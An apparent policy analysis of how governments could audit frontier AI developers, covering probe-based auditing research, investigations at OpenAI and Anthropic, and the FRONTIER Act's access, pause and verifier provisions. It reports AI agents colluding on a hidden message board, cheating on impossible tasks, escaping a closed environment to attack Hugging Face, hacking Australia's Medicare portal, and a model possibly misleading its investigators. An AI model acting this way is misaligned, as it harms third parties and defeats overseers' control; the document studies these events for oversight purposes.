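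The researchers describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, but they want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. An audit of the July restart would need at least AAL-2, because test results for one system can't show how the company made a decision.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. For now, every honest audit report therefore has to state an assumption that the company didn't hide or forge anything important. Readers should look for that assumption before relying on the report's conclusion.

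Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A finding that OpenAI's restart procedure was adequate could become outdated as soon as OpenAI rewrote it, while a finding about what the company did on 7 July would stay valid unless new evidence appeared.

### What deeper access adds

Developers are reluctant to let auditors look inside a model because it could expose trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much such access helps and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of it.

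The researchers simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks. They varied the probes' access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the numerical scores behind it, to its hidden layers, which hold the intermediate steps of its calculation. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times to separate real effects from luck.

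In the first task, the probe estimated whether a model treated two groups differently:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a model approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15. Across 1,650 small models, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how many queries it had. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those.

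The second task was to catch a developer that secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Each probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes given only the final answers scored about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. On average, adding the numerical score raised AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data helped little.

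In the third task, probes tried to detect lies by four large language models. Access and data both helped:

| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor who had one layer would gain little from getting access to the rest. However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. Even with all the available data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to chance for two of the models. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they fit the familiar ones too closely.

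An auditor could therefore count a model's failures through an ordinary programming interface, but would struggle to tell from the answers alone whether the company had passed on the model's real responses. That is a good reason to ask for access to the model's hidden layers. The lie-detection results are less encouraging, and an auditor shouldn't base a finding on a probe that might score 0.67 on the lies that matter.

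The study is a limited guide to law because its first two tasks used tiny models with five input variables, and none of its tasks involved reconstructing a human decision. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could use the same method to measure the value of logs and internal documents. One message from the person who approved the July restart might be more useful evidence about that decision than all of the model's hidden layers.

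### What OpenAI let outsiders investigate

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let Wijk and colleagues investigate seven questions. These covered which models took part, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed it or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

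The investigators therefore never examined who had let the June run continue or who had approved the restart. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later, so they had very little information about the 27 June alert.

Within those limits, the researchers got a lot of access. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits after the researchers flagged gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they got 1,196, some of which were also in the first set. These were chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the shared message board. An auditor should ask early how the company selected its documents, because the first search reflects what the company already thinks happened.

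They also spoke to nine researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, which supports OpenAI's statement that the research model carried out most of the attack. They also reported that an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Anyone auditing the restart should ask whether the person who approved it knew this.

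The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a competitor's model would remove the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor process its transcripts. An open-weight model on the auditor's own computers would avoid both problems, if it were good enough.

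OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The European Commission would want that information to decide whether the model legally counted as being on the market.

### What METR found at Anthropic

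METR's assessment of Anthropic went deeper, but its subject was how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It interviewed staff and saw unreleased models' test scores and data on training and computing power. A committee of British MPs has asked to see the full assessment.

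METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of tests gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which an outsider couldn't have tested.

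METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them around 12 times as productive, because they had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An auditor should be equally careful with staff who say after an accident that they had always thought a test was safe, or dangerous.

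METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but it is not a reason to refuse the MPs' request for a confidential copy.

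METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so readers can't easily judge how serious the understatement was. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, could ask to see both versions.

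In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. An auditor of a safety decision also has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because a company may be right that a model is safe and still lack good enough grounds for releasing it.

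Outside evidence can also help show whether a company's own rule applies. Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. An auditor would want to know when staff first expected this.

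### Who decides what reviewers may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish their findings. In private, they were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could take their secrets to competitors.

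The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over whole reports, only the removal of confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

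Later in October, Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. At the first, evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have this access, along with office space and company computers, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

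METR's terms come close to what an auditor needs, and Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. But Anthropic decides which reviewers get those terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is still at the first level.

Another proposal would have company employees watch evaluators as they work. This might protect trade secrets, but it would be a bad way to learn about dissent, because few people will criticise their manager in front of a colleague. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that also asks for protection from retaliation.

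### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

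The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. An investigator would need the policy in force at the time, the messages the researchers sent to METR, any permission they had, and examples of how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern.

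Whoever is right, employees who talk to outside reviewers now have more reason to worry. The law may not help them much. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and METR is neither. A public auditor could give staff a safer option if the law protected anyone who answered its questions. The auditor should still check their answers against the records, because employees can misremember or hold a grudge.

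### Government auditors or supervised private ones

A government can audit developers with its own staff, or supervise private auditors who do the work.

Private reviewers have been faster so far. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI announced that its models had caused the break-in. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same week, and in early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies. But the private team had a narrow set of questions and could not have started without OpenAI's consent.

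Neither government nor private auditors have a clear lead in expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, while the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models is small. Private groups can specialise, as SecureBio does, or combine their staff for one audit. Both kinds of auditor hire from the same small pool, which includes the developers' own employees. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

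Private reviewers have a problem with independence even when they take no money. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on OpenAI, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A government auditor with legal powers doesn't need an invitation, but it depends on politicians. The White House was able to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

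METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the developers, though they give it computing credits. In six months it secured about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may pay over several years. Donations are unlikely to cover yearly audits of every large developer. The usual alternative is for the developer to pay, but in Illinois the developer will also choose the auditor. A levy on developers would work better if a public body chose the auditor and set the fee.

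The best argument against leaving all auditing to government is that it would concentrate too much power. The Trump administration has already used unpublished standards to decide which models companies could release. If the same officials could read every developer's internal records, they would know each company's weaknesses and could favour one over another. Private auditing can become concentrated too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its review of internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A mistake in METR's methods could therefore affect the public's view of all four. METR would also be an attractive target for thieves. It reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

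On balance, a public body should hold the legal power to demand records, choose the auditor and read the unredacted report, while private specialists do most of the technical work and publish under their own names. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and the government would approve the non-profit's standards. Politicians could still pressure the public body, so a public auditor such as GAO should be able to examine it. Government staff would have to lead any case that depended on classified evidence or might end in a prosecution.

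## Drafting a statutory access power

No American law on frontier AI expressly lets officials inspect the records behind a safety decision. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the fullest proposal to change that. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though with some flaws to fix. Its main weakness for auditing is that it gives most of the access to private firms, and officials may see only part of what those firms see.

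### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
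| Large | Those that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier |

The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether the company followed its own framework.

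A licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, also judges whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because the test requires comparing, say, faster drug research with a small chance of 50 deaths. Each verifier also proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.

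The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the AI industry. But the bill doesn't give GAO a right to see verifiers' or developers' files, so it would have to rely on the licensing office's records and on people willing to talk.

### Which office is in charge, and who pays for it

Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The comparison below takes the draft's terms from Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

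| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Funding | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029, plus fees from large developers and verifiers | No sum; fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them |
| Hiring | May pay experts more than the normal federal scale | No special power |
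| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None in the summary | Yes |
| Protection for employees | Yes | None |
| State laws | Overrides those aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Overrides those in three areas, with no end date |

The June draft's $100 million is ten times CAISI's current budget, although Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. The FRONTIER Act gives its new office much of the same work but almost no funding. Within 180 days, the office would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the office licenses one with capacity for a client, so an understaffed office could delay that requirement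 indefinitely.

There is a case for separating the office from CAISI, as there is for keeping British testers and regulators apart. But both texts let the Commerce Secretary, who decided in June when Anthropic could offer Fable again, appoint the person in charge. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require Senate confirmation, which would give the Under Secretary at least some independent standing. A separate June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Department set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation, so Congress may have to choose among three designs.

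### State laws and the bill's prospects

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause has no delayed start date, but the federal duties on frameworks and audits begin at least a year after enactment. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its framework rules months before any federal ones applied.

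The bill also doesn't specify what happens to the clause if a court strikes down the federal duties. Courts usually keep the rest of a law in such cases, so if developers won a First Amendment case against the reporting rules, the clause could still prevent states from replacing those rules.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later the text still wasn't out, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. The revised bill would now let state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law is more protective. Comparing whole laws could be hard, because one might have a shorter deadline and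 the other a broader definition of an incident. Comparing them duty by duty and keeping the stricter version of each would be easier.

The House sent HB9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a single select panel on AI because they want to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

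### Whom to cover

A legislature can define a frontier developer by computing power, money or what its models can do. Computing power is the easiest for a company to predict. A revenue threshold exempts small firms, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions and sells nothing. If such a company had spent $3 billion on training, it would escape the heavier duties in California's law, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act.

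A threshold based only on spending avoids this gap. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework for federal law. It covers any company that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Any computing threshold will go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but never lower them, which protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by capability. ARI's approach is better for safety, and a drafter can limit the regulator's power by requiring public consultation and a delay before a lower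 threshold applies.

### When access begins

Officials could get access when a developer releases a model, after an incident, on a fixed schedule, or when they have reason to suspect a problem. Release is the worst of these triggers because it doesn't cover models that the developer never releases.

The FRONTIER Act improves on the state laws' incident reporting rules. It requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model and any theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. But it doesn't define loss of control, so companies and officials would have to argue over what counts while facing a 72-hour deadline.

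Arnold and Llerena would instead make reporting depend on how much officials could learn from an event. Companies would report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as hacking, and failures of their safeguards. If a full report would distract staff from fixing the problem, the company could send a short notice first. The rule would cover many near misses, as the British business committee also wants.

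Arnold and Llerena also warn against tying reports to a company's own risk assessments without requiring those assessments, because the company could then avoid reporting by assessing less. Scheduled examinations reduce that incentive, and ARI adds examinations "for cause" after an incident report or a tip from an employee. A public body needs both, because a schedule makes it harder to single out a company the government dislikes, and an examination for cause can start before the evidence is out of date.

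### Unreleased models

The FRONTIER Act keeps the usual meaning of "deploy", which excludes models that stay inside the company, and adds internal use to particular duties. ARI defines deployment to include internal use. The bill's approach lets a legislature limit public reporting requirements to publicly released models. ARI's approach is harder to evade, because a drafter who adds internal use clause by clause may omit it from an important clause.

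Both could still allow OpenAI's likely argument that testing a model isn't "using" it. A drafter can rule out that argument by writing "trains, tests or uses". The British committee would go further and let a regulator act during development.

### Records, staff, premises and models

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier may see a very large developer's unredacted records and systems and question its staff. The Under Secretary and the attorney general may then ask for the verifier's full report and its supporting materials. Officials could read OpenAI's messages about restarting its evaluations on 7 July if the report relied on them, but the bill would give officials no right to read them if the verifier never asked for them.

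The clauses on the yearly audit contradict each other. One lets officials request only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include that report. The sponsors should keep the second clause and delete the first.

ARI would have government examiners test models and inspect safety practices themselves, at least until enough good verifiers exist. The proposal is based on the Federal Reserve, which keeps permanent teams watching the largest banks. Australia's parliamentary committee similarly recommended "employee-like access" for evaluators. The British committee's report stresses a legal power to access models, which would help testers, but they wouldn't learn from that access why a manager had approved a risky test.

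A law should separately list the powers to obtain records, conduct interviews, enter premises and examine models. The European Commission can get a model's weights but can't question the person who decided to test the model, because the rules on models cover access to weights but not interviews. The law should also mention staff messages and allow interviews without a manager in the room.

The most important choice is who judges whether a framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act leaves most of that judgment to private verifiers. ARI would let them check whether a company followed its framework, but never decide whether the framework was good enough. ARI is right, because how much risk the public should bear is partly a political question, and voters can't remove an auditing firm.

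### Records that exist before anyone asks

The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers and their verifiers to keep assessment reports and the supporting materials for at least five years, but it doesn't require anyone to record safety decisions. If a decision was made on a call, an auditor might find a report about it but no record of the discussion.

A clause that New York's legislature later dropped offered a partial solution. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A law could also require a one-page record of each major decision, written before the decision takes effect, stating who made it, which rule applied, what evidence they had and who objected. This would take little effort. Developers might fill the page with bland, lawyer-approved phrases, but a record that omitted a known warning would itself be useful evidence.

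### Secrecy and publication

Developers fear that officials will leak their secrets, either by accident or by taking them to a job at a competitor. The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, and it exempts verifiers' reports from public records requests. It doesn't expressly exempt incident reports, so companies would have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and similar material. ARI would keep filings on automated research confidential, but it too relies on the exemptions for trade secrets and proprietary information. Expressly exempting incident reports would be safer, because companies will disclose less if they expect journalists to read the reports.

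A law can also reduce the number of copies by keeping the most sensitive records and the model weights on the developer's computers, where officials would inspect them. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules on verifiers, but requires the verifier to report any rule that materially limited its work. A law should protect officials' access in the same way.

The bill doesn't require the new office to employ anyone with a security clearance. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." A developer that runs models for the Defense Department could try to cite this exclusion to keep part of its work from a verifier. A legislature should name an official with the necessary clearance who may examine such claims.

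The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days. The attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seem too broad. The public would still learn little about individual incidents, because the yearly report to Congress would anonymise and combine them. Of the filings on automated research that ARI proposes, only those about safety, testing and human oversight would get public summaries, since these matter most to the public and reveal least to competitors.

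### Penalties for refusing access

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refuses a verifier access could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it refuses, or up to $365 million for a single violation that lasts a year.

But the penalty clause's list of covered subsections omits the one that entitles officials to the verifier's full report. If a developer refused to give the Under Secretary that report, the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance but couldn't collect the daily penalty. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it affects the government's most important access right under the bill. Any daily penalty should also start only after the developer has had a chance to challenge the demand before a judge.

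### Orders to pause

Some audits will find a danger that can't wait. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the government must justify the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.
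3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one based on written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under the bill a similar order could end without a judge reviewing the evidence. The Secretary could also appoint the person running the hearing.

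ARI offers a better check on executive power. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials would have to prepare a case quickly, and judges might defer to them at first, but the officials would still have to show their evidence to a court. The best clause would combine ARI's deadline with the FRONTIER Act's requirements for written reasons, conditions for lifting the order and notice to Congress. ARI's whole system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

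The FRONTIER Act would stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another improvised order like the one in June, because the Commerce Department based that order on export controls and foreign intelligence and could cite them again. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason.

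### Keeping auditors independent

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifiers, which carries the same risk of leniency as in Illinois. The bill's main protections are licensing rules on conflicts of interest, the Under Secretary's power to revoke a licence, and GAO's yearly reports. The bill also makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity could attract firms to a risky new business, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

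ARI proposes several stronger protections:

- Developers' fees would go into a fund that the regulator runs, so no developer would pay its verifier directly.
- No verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.
- Verifiers and government examiners would rotate, with limits on moving to jobs at the companies they examined.
- Once the market matured, the government would assign one of the two verifiers for each type of risk.

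Immunity would also shrink as the public relied more on verifiers. These rules would complicate auditing, and with only a few qualified firms, a strict revenue limit might leave a developer with nobody to hire. A legislature could start with pooled fees and government-assigned verifiers, then add the revenue limit once there are enough firms to rotate.

### Employees and costs

An audit often begins with someone inside the company who knows what is missing. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but does not protect employees who do so. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised this in July. The June draft would have entitled employees and contractors who faced retaliation to reinstatement, double back pay and damages.

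Even the June draft protected only people who reported violations of federal AI law, so it might not have protected an employee who answered an auditor's questions about a lawful but reckless decision. A better clause would protect anyone who gives truthful information to a public body, or to an auditor or verifier working under the law.

Industry also objects to the cost of complying with many laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on assumptions about faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it isn't evidence that auditing a few frontier developers is expensive. A large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so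 three yearly audits at a hypothetical $5 million each would come to at most 1.5% of that spending.

The government's own costs are a more serious problem, because it needs examiners who can argue with the developers' best engineers. The June draft was right to combine public money, fees and higher pay.

### Two sample clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations, not existing or proposed law. The first makes access depend on what a model can do or how the developer uses it.

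> **Illustration 1: When the Office may examine a model**
>
> (1) The Office may require access to a covered developer's records, staff, premises and models if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a model the developer trains, tests or uses:
>
> (a) can perform a dangerous task listed in the Schedule;
>
> (b) does a substantial share of the developer's own research or software work; or
>
> (c) has entered a computer system without its owner's permission.
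>
> (2) This section applies whether or not the developer has released the model or plans to, and whatever name the developer gives it.

Paragraph (a) poses a problem because officials may need access to a model to learn what it can do. The phrase "reasonable grounds" is meant to solve this by letting officials rely on the developer's own test scores, a tip from an employee or the abilities of a similar model. A court could then review whether those grounds were good enough.

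The second clause makes anyone who claims an exemption explain it.

> **Illustration 2: Reasons for an exemption.** (1) A developer or public body that relies on an exemption for research or secrecy must give the Office a written statement within seven days. The statement must name the duty, the model and the person who made the decision, say when the exemption will end, and give the facts that justify it. (2) The Office may inspect any record it needs to check the statement. An official with the necessary clearance must examine classified records. (3) If the facts do not support the exemption, the Office must end it and give written reasons. The developer or public body may appeal to a court, and must preserve all relevant records until the court decides.

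This would add some paperwork to genuine research. A developer with hundreds of similar experiments should be able to cover them in one statement, as long as it describes the limits they share.

### The OpenAI incident

If OpenAI's research model used more than 10^26 operations in training, the FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agents escaped a closed environment and attacked another company for about three days, which fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 23 July.

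The alert of 27 June less clearly required a report. If what OpenAI's responders learned that day was enough to show a loss of control, a report was due by 30 June, 11 days before the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could argue that it still had control, because its staff could have stopped the run and chose not to.

After either report, the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment, since OpenAI is almost certainly a very large developer. The verifier could then have questioned the person who approved the restart. This would improve on current law, but officials would have had to work through the verifier, and the bill would not let them order an extra assessment of a developer in the lower tiers.

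Under the first sample clause, officials could have gone directly to OpenAI once they had reason to suspect that a model had entered Hugging Face's systems, even though OpenAI described the model as a prototype. If OpenAI had relied on a research exemption, the second clause would have given officials a dated explanation to compare with the company's plans. Neither clause would have prevented the attack unless someone had told officials about the earlier warnings in May and June.

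### The Medicare breach

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that one of its agents had hacked the Medicare statistics portal. The FRONTIER Act might not have made that warning come sooner. The agent was doing research on the internet as its task required, so OpenAI could argue that the agent had behaved badly without escaping anyone's control. If officials disagreed, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the US Commerce Department by 15 August, because its security team had recorded it by 12 August. That deadline was 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but the bill doesn't require a developer to warn the victim or the US government to tell an ally.

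The first sample clause fits this case better because the agent entered a system without its owner's permission. If Australia adopted the clause and extended it to attacks from abroad on Australian systems, its regulator could ask who had seen the evidence in August and why they waited. It would still have to enforce that demand in California. The second clause would do little because OpenAI's delay didn't depend on a research or secrecy exemption.

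The case suggests two additions that neither sample clause contains. If a developer's model enters a system, the developer should have to warn that system's owner within 72 hours. Regulators should also be free to share urgent reports with trusted foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies benefit from sharing information about AI security incidents.

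### A release that rests on a disputed self-assessment

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it decided that the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have required extra safeguards under its reading of its own framework. A watchdog group read the framework differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its framework, and a verifier would have assessed whether the framework was adequate. The Under Secretary could also have set minimum requirements that forced the company to define autonomy in a measurable way. But the Act would not have required anyone to settle the dispute before the release, and the audit might have come months after it.

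The first sample clause would let officials examine the model if the Schedule listed advanced hacking, because OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. They could then read earlier drafts of the framework and see the tests behind the finding on autonomy. The second clause wouldn't cover the case, because OpenAI hadn't claimed an exemption for research or secrecy. The drafter could fix this by also requiring a statement when a developer decides that a model falls below a threshold in its own framework.

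Officials would still need a rule for what happens while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI would halt development or release until the dispute is resolved. As it stands, that could let any competitor delay a release by complaining. A narrower rule would allow a halt only when the public body itself finds a serious reason to doubt the company's assessment, puts that reason in writing and asks a court within 72 hours to extend the halt.
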